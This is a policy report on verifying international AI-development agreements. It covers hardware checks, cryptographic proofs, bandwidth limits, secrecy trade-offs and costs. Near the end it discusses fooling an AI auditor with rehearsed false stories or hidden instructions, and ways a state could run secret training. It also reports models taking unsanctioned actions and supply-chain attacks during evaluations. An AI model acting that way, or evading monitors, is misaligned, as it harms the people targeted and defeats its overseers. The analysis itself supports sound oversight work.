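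Even a perfect device of this kind would not detect the secret training run, because chips that train a model mostly exchange data inside the building. It would make the finished model hard to get out, but a state could still keep the model inside and send out short, valuable answers. To catch the run in progress, the verifier would need taps between the chips, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to require redesigned hardware around the chips.

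### Cryptographic proofs of model outputs

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without a trusted chip or cluster. The prover turns the whole computation into a huge set of equations and commits to the intermediate values, so it can't change them later. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any value were false. The verifier can check the answers on an ordinary computer without having the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the values.

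Proofs have become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) compares a new system with zkLLM, from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic partners published in November 2026.

| System and date | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Tokens in the proof or batch | Proving time | Multiple of ordinary computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One NVIDIA A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | Not given |
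| FlashProve, November 2026 | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | One NVIDIA H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 71–93 |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives the multiple for FlashProve, which compares proving time with the time well-optimised software takes to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives almost the same range, 70 to 95. Sable's multiples look better partly because Solberg compares proving with his own, slower software. Compared with a faster standard system, Sable's multiple of 50 rises to about 90.

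The two newer systems also prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply but isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the text.

Older estimates of proving time are too high. *DiFR* (2025) repeated a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That calculation assumes a new proof for every token, but Sable proves a whole reply at once.

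Even so, proving everything would use almost all of a state's computing power. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the original work, fewer than 20,000 of the million chips would be free for useful work, with the rest generating proofs. A state willing to give up 50,000 chips could prove about one reply in 1,000, or re-run about one in 20.

Proofs also require changes to the model. Ordinary systems round numbers in ways that are hard to express as exact equations, so the state would have to run a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3 percent of the time. Its versions of two newer models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the loss of quality may be tolerable.

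Researchers have found faster proofs that guarantee less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values inside a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The prover then reveals a small random selection of those values. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that correct and incorrect computations are easy to tell apart, and the proof must include some of the model's weights.

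Song keeps the weights hidden and leaves the model unchanged by proving only 315 random pieces of the work behind each reply. At that setting, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Lowering the share it could skip to 10 percent would take 2,073 pieces, or about 6.6 times as much proving. Song needs such large samples because the prover derives the random selection from its own data and could privately retry until it got a convenient one. If someone else supplies the random numbers, as the verifier could in an agreement between states, 153 pieces are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

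Cryptographic proofs are already a practical way to show that a particular answer came from a particular model. An agreement might require a model to pass a safety test with 1,000 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. For a 32-billion-parameter model with public weights, Sable could prove the source of all 1,000 answers in about 26 hours on one chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

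However, these proofs would do little to help find a secret training run. Song notes that a proof shows the provider has a correct record of the computation but doesn't show which chip performed it. A state could prove that every answer it declared was computed correctly while using 20,000 other chips to train a model it never mentioned.

### Proofs of training

Proofs of training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token passage on models with one to two billion parameters. Softmax, the operation a model uses to decide how much weight each token gives to the others, took more than half of that time. These times cover only the model's forward pass through the text, but training also requires working out how to change the model afterwards.

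By comparison, each step in training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B processed about 16 million tokens, over 31,000 times as many, on a model more than 200 times larger. Model size may be less of an obstacle than the number of tokens, since proving time in the same experiments rose only 8.3-fold for a model 104 times larger.

Proofs are closer to being usable for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the adjustment to a small set of added parameters. Each step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove, or 31.2 seconds with twice as many added parameters. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. A laptop could then check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds.

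For the large runs in the example, re-execution is the better choice for now. Even if someone could prove training as efficiently as Sable proves inference, the 149 segments would take about 11,000 chips instead of 230. But the verifier would no longer need a trusted cluster, which might justify the extra chips for two states that could never agree on how to build one.

### Limiting the data that chips can exchange

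States could also slow some computation on purpose. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer queries mainly need to receive and send text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes using this difference by putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

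Their example uses the training of Llama 3.1 405B on NVIDIA H100 chips. At every step, which took 6.2 seconds, each group had to share its gradients, the corrections it had worked out for the model. These are 405 billion numbers of two bytes each, so

812 gigabytes / 6.2 seconds = 131 gigabytes per second

in each direction. A group that only reads queries handles about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each, which comes to 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

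A cheater would use training methods that need less communication. Based on experiments, Scher and Thiergart think groups of chips could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would lower the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second), which is enough for the queries but about 100 times too slow for that kind of training. In the running example, a secret run on 20,000 chips would need 156 groups working together over these connections.

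The prover could instead split the model's layers among the groups, which would then pass on partial results rather than gradients. Under the same limit, this would process only 12.5 tokens a second. Even with 100-fold compression, it would be about 2,000 times slower than the original training.

The limit would also affect an honest state, because loading the full model into a group would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow fast transfers at set times, such as once every 48 hours. A cheating state could share gradients then, but at the original speed its groups would run about 28,000 training steps between transfers. The experiments they cite tested no more than 500 steps between exchanges.

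The limit causes a bigger problem for faster inference. At the 2,000 tokens per chip per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, a group would need 544 kilobytes per second. The limit would hold it to 23 percent of its normal speed. If the limit applied to all million chips, the lost computation would equal switching off 770,000 of them. Compression could avoid this loss entirely, since Scher and Thiergart think text probably needs less than one bit per token. But if the operator sent each token in 200 bytes of packaging, the answers alone would take 51 megabytes per second, about four times what the secret training needs. The operator would have to add the packaging outside the limited connection.

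Scher and Thiergart, who did these calculations in 2024, offer the limit only as an illustration. If new training methods reduced the communication needed by another factor of 100, the requirement would fall to 131 kilobytes per second, almost exactly the limit. The limit also lets text through, so groups could still generate training data for a model trained elsewhere.

Since the agreement in the example allows declared training, the two states could limit only the chips they set aside for inference and check the others by re-execution. That would leave fewer chips to sample, but a state could no longer quickly move chips between inference and training.

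### The methods compared

The losses below are for a state with one million chips, and assume that figures from small tests hold at that scale.

| Method | What it can prove | Overhead | Chips lost | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution of 1% of work | Sampled work gives the declared result | 1%, plus the unknown cost of repeatability | 10,000 or more | Feasible for short segments; needs trusted clusters and tests for faked work |
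| Confidential computing, inference | Approved software started on the chip | 1–3% on up to eight B200s, with tuned software | 10,000–30,000 | On sale; security against states doubtful |
| Confidential computing, training | Approved software started on the chip | 10–13% on eight B200s | 100,000–130,000 | On sale; no measurement across servers |
| Secure Gateway Device | Data entering and leaving matches declared work | Estimated delay of 10–100 milliseconds | Almost none, plus re-execution | Design and software simulation |
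| Cryptographic proof of outputs | An answer came from a particular model | 41–93 times the original work | About 50,000 to prove one answer in 1,000 | Working prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Training calculations were correct | 41–59 seconds per 512 tokens, forward pass only, 1–2 billion parameters | No usable estimate | Early experiments on small models |
| Bandwidth limits | Groups of chips are not jointly training a large model | Inference loses 0–77% of its speed, depending on compression | 0–770,000 | Example calculation; uses mostly existing equipment |

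## What does verification reveal to a rival, and can that be limited?

A state that can spare the chips for stronger checks may still refuse the checks because of what its rival would learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on arms of any kind. Daley and Harack et al. both build on their work but reach different conclusions about AI.

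### Enough access for one side, too much for the other

Arms are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a bargain that gives each what it would have gained by arming, without the expense. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they so rarely strike one, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states refuse to do this. Its logic runs as follows:

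1. The prover can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs something and may fail.
2. The verifier offers concessions as long as the prover doesn't arm, and withdraws them if it detects cheating.
3. The prover complies only if the chance of detection is high enough to outweigh the temptation. This sets a minimum level of access, the "transparency requirement".
4. If spies and satellites already provide that chance, the states can make a deal without inspections. If not, the prover has to let inspectors in.
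5. Inspectors also see the prover's weaknesses, which would help the verifier in a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain level of access, the verifier would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum, the "security requirement".
6. A deal is possible only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum.

In simplified notation, the two requirements are

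d × [s + P(1 − s)] × (T − A − C) ≥ d × s × (W − C) − k

1 + d × A + d × [s × W + (1 − s) × N] − k ≤ T

- P is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm within one period, such as a month.
- s is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is its cost.
- d is how much the states value the next period compared with this one.
- T is the total value the two states have to divide, which equals 1/(1 − d).
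- W is what the prover can expect once it has armed.
- A and C are what the verifier and the prover can expect from a conflict while the inspections are in force.
- N is what the prover can expect if it expels the inspectors and then fails to arm.

In an invented example, d is 0.9 (so T is 10), s is 0.2, k is 0.1, W is 9 and N is 3. Without inspections, the verifier detects nothing, A is 5 and C is 3. If inspections exposed no weaknesses, a 43 percent chance of detection would be enough for a deal, and no level of access would be too high. If every 10 percentage points of detection moved 0.1 from C to A, a deal would need at least a 49 percent chance of detection and could tolerate at most 91 percent. If every 10 points moved 0.2, it would need at least 57 percent but could tolerate at most 46 percent, so no level of access would work.

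The conflict between verification and secrecy is worse when the restricted item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when the site holds other secrets. AI has both problems, since the same chips can be used to train a company's chatbot and to plan military operations.

### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

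Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A state that keeps inspectors out of an AI facility may likewise be complying with the agreement.

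Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could count ships under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The powers never agreed on limits on armies or air forces.

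The INF Treaty is the most useful precedent because the two sides rescued it by changing the inspections. The United States first demanded access to missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed monitoring a single factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type but hide the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviets could conceal some violations under this plan, but they accepted the loss of certainty because the plan also protected American secrets.

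### Where the argument is weaker

Soviet leaders came to accept inspections partly because they decided their military was hiding waste and incompetence more than anything vital. This casts some doubt on Coe and Vaynman's evidence, since a government that says inspections would endanger it may be mistaken or making excuses.

Some critics doubt that rivals want a deal at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the idea that hostile opponents will limit capabilities they consider critical. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be open to a bargain before anyone can usefully design checks for it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a hostile state would rather get what it wants without paying for arms, if the other side offers enough. A state that expects AI to bring it a lasting lead could demand more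 than anyone would offer. Still, an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

Domestic politics may also matter more than Coe and Vaynman's model implies. They treat it largely as a result of the conflict over access, with hawks objecting because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much. Vaynman's later book gives it a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues that leadership changes and social unrest create uncertainty that can make agreements possible.

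The model assumes that inspections cost nothing and never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that modest costs and a few false alarms would not change their results much. In AI, however, costs could be high and false alarms common, and both make a deal less valuable, which narrows the range of acceptable access. The main model also assumes that only one state can arm, but this matters less because Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both can.

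### What AI inspectors could learn

Some of the secrets at stake belong to the prover and some to the verifier.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Checks most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Use the finished model without paying to train it | Re-execution, safety tests |
| Algorithms and training code | Get more out of its own chips | Re-execution, reading training records, interviews |
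| User data | Read private conversations and business secrets | Re-running queries, network taps |
| Military uses | Learn about plans, abilities and weaknesses | Any check of what a chip was computing |
| Data center locations | Choose targets for sabotage, hacking or missiles | Site visits, sensor readings that record the time |
| The verifier's tests | Train a model to pass them | Safety tests on the prover's computers |

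Searching inspectors at the door protects a developer's model weights, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data, but it doesn't stop an inspector from remembering an improvement to a training algorithm that fits in a sentence. States often overlook the verifier's own secrets, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that these need as much protection as the developer's.

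A cheap precaution is to keep AI chips away from other secrets. Harack and colleagues advise states to avoid placing AI facilities next to advanced military hardware, starting now.

### Leaks and break-ins

An inspector can notice a secret during a permitted visit without breaking any rule, and the states can respond by limiting what the visit covers. A rival could also use verification equipment to hack in. Every meter or recorder that sends data out of a building adds a possible route for an attack, and a convincing check requires an almost continuous flow of data. Harack and colleagues note that nobody believes any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, even without this equipment.

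Some attacks would need no hacking. Harack and colleagues consider sealing military AI chips in a shipping container after a joint inspection, then letting the owner hide the container anywhere. Its sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. But a rival could set off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes in several places, note when each one showed up in the readings, and work out where the container was. Less precise sensors would make this harder but would also be worse at detecting tampering.

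New equipment can also improve security. Harack and colleagues expect the scrutiny that comes with verification to uncover weaknesses that owners would otherwise miss. They suggest developing the devices openly and paying outsiders who find flaws.

### Letting out only a verdict

Harack and colleagues' main proposal is a neutral data center that both states would build, guard and inspect. It is a larger version of the trusted cluster. As with re-execution, the prover commits to its data with hashes and later brings the data to the center. The center then runs the verifier's secret tests on it, reports the result to both sides and deletes everything.

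The verifier gives up a lot in return. It can test only what the prover brings, so it still needs compute accounting and a search for hidden sites. It must also rely on a facility that the host state could tamper with or seize. If the result is "fail", the verifier may not know why, and it will have little evidence to show other governments.

Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. China and the United States each cover a little under 10 million square kilometres, so a verifier that could ask whether a military site was in one half of the country, then in one half of that half, and so on, could locate it to within about 9 square kilometres after only 20 answers. The prover therefore has to approve the code used to ask the questions, even if the verifier keeps some of the test data secret.

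The hardware needs joint approval too. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest building the monitoring devices from simpler, older kinds of chip, which the two states could make together or test thoroughly. The states could also take apart a random sample. If five of 100 recorders had hidden transmitters, taking apart 50 would miss all five less than 3 percent of the time, but if only one did, it would be missed half the time. Simpler devices are also slower, so they could record what enters and leaves a group of chips but probably not everything the chips send one another.

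### Auditors who can't tell what they saw

Automated tests find only what their designers thought of, while a human auditor can follow up on something odd, so Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to trust human auditors more than purely automated checks. But the prover will worry that the auditor might remember or smuggle out more than the verdict.

States could isolate human auditors inside the secure facility, search them when they leave and let them report only "compliant" or "not compliant". But isolated auditors couldn't compare what they saw with intelligence reports at home. Their government would have to act on a conclusion it couldn't examine and trust that nobody had bribed or threatened the auditors. The auditors could also remember a useful algorithm and reveal it after they went home.

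The two states could load an AI auditor that both had inspected into the neutral data center. It would read the secret records, release only its answer to an agreed question and erase everything else. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a small system of this kind, in which language models process several parties' private data inside protected hardware while a model from another developer monitors and paraphrases. One test used 250 Wikipedia abstracts as stand-ins for secret documents, so it does not show whether such a system could find signs of cheating in three months of training records.

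The verifier would have to accept the AI auditor's weaknesses. A prover with its own copy of the auditing model could revise a false story until the model accepted it, or hide instructions to the model in the records. The verifier could measure some of these weaknesses beforehand by planting violations in practice records and running the auditor thousands of times, which is impossible with human auditors. Using several auditors from different developers would make it harder to rehearse a false story, though the same deception might still work on all of them.

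### The confidential evaluation pilots

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried out a way to test a secret model with secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used an enclave, a part of a computer that uses confidential computing to hide data from the operator. Anthropic and the Institute reviewed and signed the test code, sent their material to the enclave in encrypted form, and shut the enclave down afterwards.

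Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people accounted for most of the time. The process would probably take far longer between two suspicious governments.

The trial put no real secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The tester could see the model's full design. The trial team also warned that a large group of chips might leak information through the timing of messages between them.

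Google DeepMind then piloted double-blind evaluations on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and announced the result in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026). The nonprofit AVERI ran one set of test questions, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied and ran another set. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers never saw the weights and that Google never saw the questions or the answers.

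*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side could approve code that the other wanted to keep partly secret. The owner may black out sections if the software confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. This did not fully work in practice because Google's model relied on proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace. AVERI went ahead knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code.

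Google also owned the cloud that hosted the enclave, and its services signed and checked the report of what software was running. So AVERI relied partly on Google to keep AVERI's questions secret from Google. That may be good enough between a company and a nonprofit that want to cooperate. Two rival states would need much more, because the protection depends on the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer not working together against a user, and a government might order them to do so.

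Technical protection does not guarantee access, even between allies. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute's pre-release testing, although similar American organisations received access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Does better analysis always reveal more?

Daley describes a cycle in which one side protects its secrets, leaving the other unsure whether it is complying, so the other demands more access. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle, because the tools that find violations in monitoring data can also find information the agreement doesn't cover.

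Harack and colleagues agree that transparency and security often conflict, but they think good design can reduce the conflict. They argue that a check that revealed only compliance would involve no conflict, though they don't expect any real system to achieve this.

Power metering partly supports both sides of the argument. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who measures a chip's power draw 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip, even when confidential computing is switched on. Kimpson's chip monitor took almost 200,000 readings a second. If the verifier received them directly, the same readings that reveal hidden training could also reveal secrets, as Daley fears.

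But the verifier does not need the readings. The building meters in the earlier example, which take two readings a second in each of 100 data centers, would produce about 1.6 billion readings over 90 days. If a trusted cluster analysed them and reported one verdict per building per day, the verifier would receive 9,000 yes-or-no answers, or little more than a kilobyte. Better analysis would make those answers more accurate without making them longer.

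Better analysis could also reduce the need for intrusive visits. In that example, the daily checks would wrongly flag about nine buildings, and inspectors might want to enter each one. A method with a tenth of the false alarm rate would wrongly flag about one. In this case better analysis reduces exposure, contrary to Daley's argument.

Daley's argument is stronger for data that have already left the prover's control. A rival that receives raw power readings or a list of sites can store them and analyse them again with each new generation of AI. His political argument also holds, because a government that can announce "nine failures" and nothing more will face demands to see inside those nine buildings. Harack and colleagues' answer requires the analysis to stay in a secure place, and nobody has yet built one that two rival states would trust.

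### When AI can find the weaknesses

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or equipment that the victim trusts, in simulations without permission. Monitoring devices are also trusted equipment, so states should not assume that only a large team of human experts could find a new flaw in one. States can use AI models to look for flaws before installing a device, but neither state will know whether its rival has a better model and has found a flaw it missed.

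This favours devices that do very little. Two states could check almost every line of code in a recorder that only computes hashes. A neutral data center that runs modern AI models would hold the most valuable secrets, but it would be the hardest to check because it needs far more software.

The models under test can also be a threat. OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. A neutral data center would therefore have to contain the models it tests as well as keep out the rival state's spies. States might prefer a weaker AI auditor for the same reason, though it would miss more.

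AI might also find mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography, so a device should not depend on one algorithm staying secure for the life of a treaty. A weak hash function could let a prover swap its records after committing to them. A weak signature scheme could let the prover forge the report on which program a chip ran. If the encryption failed, a rival that had copied the encrypted data years earlier could read it. States can prepare by making the algorithms replaceable and by not letting a rival keep copies of encrypted secrets. Replacing an algorithm is harder when manufacturers have built its keys permanently into chips.

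A state that finds such a weakness may keep it secret. A Chinese negotiator might therefore ask whether American agencies know how to break an algorithm that American engineers propose, and Americans could ask the same about a Chinese proposal. To address this, each state could choose an algorithm and the device could use both, encrypting everything twice and requiring two signatures on every report. A rival would then have to break both algorithms to read the data or forge a report.

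## How much money would verification take?

Money is easier to add up than lost security, delay or slower computation, but there are few records of actual spending on AI verification. Baker and colleagues list what states would have to develop or buy, including sensors, network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and trusted clusters. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, so nobody can give a firm price for it. The best evidence comes from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, under which governments have paid for inspections for decades.

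### What the missile treaties cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the United States would spend on inspections and on carrying out the treaties. US consumer prices have risen about 2.5-fold since then, so its estimates would be about 2.5 times as large in today's dollars.

| US cost | 1990 dollars | Today's dollars | What it would buy |
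|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, one-time | $300–520 million | $750 million–1.3 billion | Destroying missiles, first inspections, a permanent monitoring post at one factory in each country |
| INF Treaty, per year | $35–75 million | $90–190 million | 10 to 20 short-notice visits by each side, permanent monitoring |
| START, one-time | $410 million–1.83 billion | $1.0–4.6 billion | Destroying weapons, first inspections, monitoring posts at four or five factories in each country |
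| START, per year | $100–390 million | $250–980 million | 25 to 35 short-notice visits in each country, 10 to 20 visits to suspect sites, permanent monitoring |

Much of the one-time cost had little to do with verification, since between $260 million and $1.09 billion of the START figure was for destroying American silos, bombers and other equipment.

Protecting secrets from inspectors was expensive too. The Soviet Union could keep monitors outside a missile factory in Magna, Utah, and preparing the site cost the United States $105 million to $110 million. Most of that reportedly went on securing communications in the area so that the monitors couldn't listen in. The American monitoring post at Votkinsk cost less than half as much, even with an X-ray machine that had cost about $40 million to develop and build. In an AI agreement, a state might likewise spend more on protecting secrets from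 its rival's inspectors than on sending its own.

*The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) compares the forecasts with lower estimates that Congress's auditors made a year later. The Congressional Budget Office had expected visits to Soviet bases to cost $10 million to $20 million over ten years. The auditors put them at $7.5 million, or about $60,000 a visit (about $150,000 today). For the two permanent posts, they estimated $12.4 million a year instead of $30 million to $50 million. The posts still cost about ten times as much as a full year's visits, and Krass doubted that the posts were worth it.

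Some of this saving came from different accounting. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated what a private firm would charge for the whole job. The later figures left out most of the military inspectors' pay and the cost of the FBI watching the Soviet visitors. Krass thought such hidden costs typically added only a few percent, but that seems low if they include most of the inspectors' pay.

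START became cheaper before it took effect, partly because negotiators cut the number of permanent posts to one in each country. When inspections had barely begun, Krass forecast that the treaty's recurring costs would be $50 million to $100 million a year, or roughly $110 million to $220 million in today's money.

The Reagan administration insisted on using CORRTEX, a method for measuring the size of underground nuclear tests with a cable buried beside the bomb, to verify a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited tests to 150 kilotons. The Congressional Budget Office expected verification of the testing treaties to cost $85 million to $200 million at the start, then $50 million to $100 million a year. For a test at the limit, CORRTEX would have narrowed the likely range of readings from 100–225 kilotons to 115–195. Krass could find no military use for the extra precision. Both countries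 then stopped testing, but keeping inspectors on standby still cost about $4 million a year.

None of these figures includes satellites. According to unofficial sources cited by the Congressional Budget Office, one of the best imaging satellites cost about $1.5 billion in 1990, but the United States was buying them for other reasons anyway. Krass guessed that if arms control accounted for a tenth of the budgets of the main satellite and eavesdropping agencies, that would be about $1 billion a year. The United States spent about as much on all the other arms control work he counted, including aid to former Soviet republics.

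Even so, the Congressional Budget Office expected the five agreements it studied to eventually save at least $9 billion a year through smaller forces, against recurring costs of at most $0.7 billion a year. The AI agreement in the example would bring no such savings, because both states may keep building.

### What three inspectorates spend now

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or about $200 million at an assumed $1.17 to the euro. In 2025, on a budget of about the same size, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. Dividing the whole budget by the number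 of field verifications gives about €57,000 per verification.

The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) has a 2026 budget of $139.31 million and more than 300 staff, according to its page *The Organization*. Its main product is a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. More than 130 of them needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The organisation has put off replacing major equipment by making it last longer, but warns that it can't do so indefinitely. Buyers of a million power sensors would eventually have to replace their equipment too.

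The chemical weapons inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has much less to spend. It set aside €33.2 million (about $39 million) for verification in 2026, out of a total of €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025). This pays for 210 inspections of chemical industry sites, among other work. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation said the usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic was 241 and urged the OPCW to return to it in 2027.

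### An estimate for one million chips

The estimate below covers five years of checks on one state's chips, housed in 100 data centers with 50 chips to a rack.

| Budget line | Low case | High case | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $50 million a year: $250 million | $250 million a year: $1.25 billion | Each government |
| Sensors | One per rack, 20,000 at $1,000: $20 million | One per chip, 1,000,000 at $500: $500 million | The verifier |
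| Installation | $500 per sensor: $10 million | $500 per sensor: $500 million | Data center owners or their government |
| Trusted cluster | 10,000 chips at $40,000: $400 million | 10,000 chips at $80,000: $800 million | Both states |
| Inspectors and escorts | 200 people at $150,000 a year: $150 million | 1,000 people at $300,000 a year: $1.5 billion | The verifier for inspectors, the host for escorts |
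| Maintenance | 5% of equipment cost a year: $105 million | 10% of equipment cost a year: $650 million | The verifier for sensors, both states for the cluster |
| **Total for five years** | **$935 million** | **$5.2 billion** | |

The staff costs are based on Congressional Budget Office figures of $250 a day for a military inspector and $500 for a contractor, including benefits and living expenses. Over 240 working days, that comes to $150,000 and $300,000 a year in today's money. The high figure for research is about half of what the United States spent on verification research for all its treaties in 1994. Krass puts that spending at about $220 million a year, or $490 million in today's money, excluding secret work on satellites and other intelligence tools.

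All the other prices and quantities are assumptions. The price per chip in the trusted cluster includes servers, network equipment and a secure building. The low case has one inspector and one escort per data center, and the high case has five of each.

The trusted cluster is the largest cost in the low case, at 43 percent of the total. Its 10,000 chips can re-run 1 percent of the state's work. A cluster of 230 chips, enough for the 149 random segments in the earlier example, would cost about $9 million and cut the low total by more than half, to about $450 million. The two states should therefore decide how much work they need to re-run before they argue over the price of chips.

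Staff are the largest expense in the high case, at 29 percent of the total, followed by research at 24 percent. Sensors on every chip would give the verifier cleaner readings than sensors on every rack, but they would cost $1 billion to buy and install, compared with $30 million.

Permanent monitoring posts would cost far more than anything in the table. The United States spent $12.4 million a year, or about $33 million in today's money, on the two INF posts. This covered American monitors at one factory and hosting Soviet monitors at another, so it is a fair guess at what both countries together spent on one site. A similar post at each of the 100 data centers would cost $3.3 billion a year, more than three times the yearly cost of the high case. The comparison is crude, since guarding the gates of a missile factory is a different job from watching a data center, but it suggests that states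 should prefer random visits unless they have a reason to stay at a particular site.

The table leaves out network taps, because nobody has a working version to price. It also leaves out the search for hidden data centers. Intelligence agencies would pay for most of that search from secret budgets. The second omission matters more, because a state could spend the full $5.2 billion on declared chips without improving its chance of finding a hidden site.

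Lost computing time is not included either. A 5 percent slowdown would cost the computers' owners $2 billion to $4 billion in wasted capacity at the prices in the table.

### If insecure chips need replacing

If existing chips are too insecure for verification, replacing them could cost more than everything else combined. Replacing a million chips would cost $30 billion, assuming $30,000 per chip and no new buildings. Replacing a tenth of them would cost $3 billion, twice the largest item in the high case.

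The share of this cost attributed to the agreement depends partly on accounting. The Congressional Budget Office did not count the destruction of American chemical weapons as a cost of arms control, because Congress had already ordered it. Data center owners also replace old chips without any agreement. If a chip lasts five years and verification forces its owner to replace it a year early, the agreement is responsible for roughly a fifth of the price, or $6 billion for a million chips. If states waited for normal replacement, they would pay only for the added security features.

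States could avoid some of this expense by choosing checks that work with insecure chips. Baker and colleagues note that analog sensors and some network taps could be retrofitted to existing hardware. Even an expensive sensor may therefore cost less overall if it saves a state from buying new chips.

### Splitting the bill

The INF Treaty offers a simple way for two rivals to divide the cost. Each country paid its own inspectors and flew them to the other country's border. The host paid for escorts, local travel, meals and lodging. At the permanent monitoring posts, the inspecting country bought the sensors, and the host built the fences, roads and housing.

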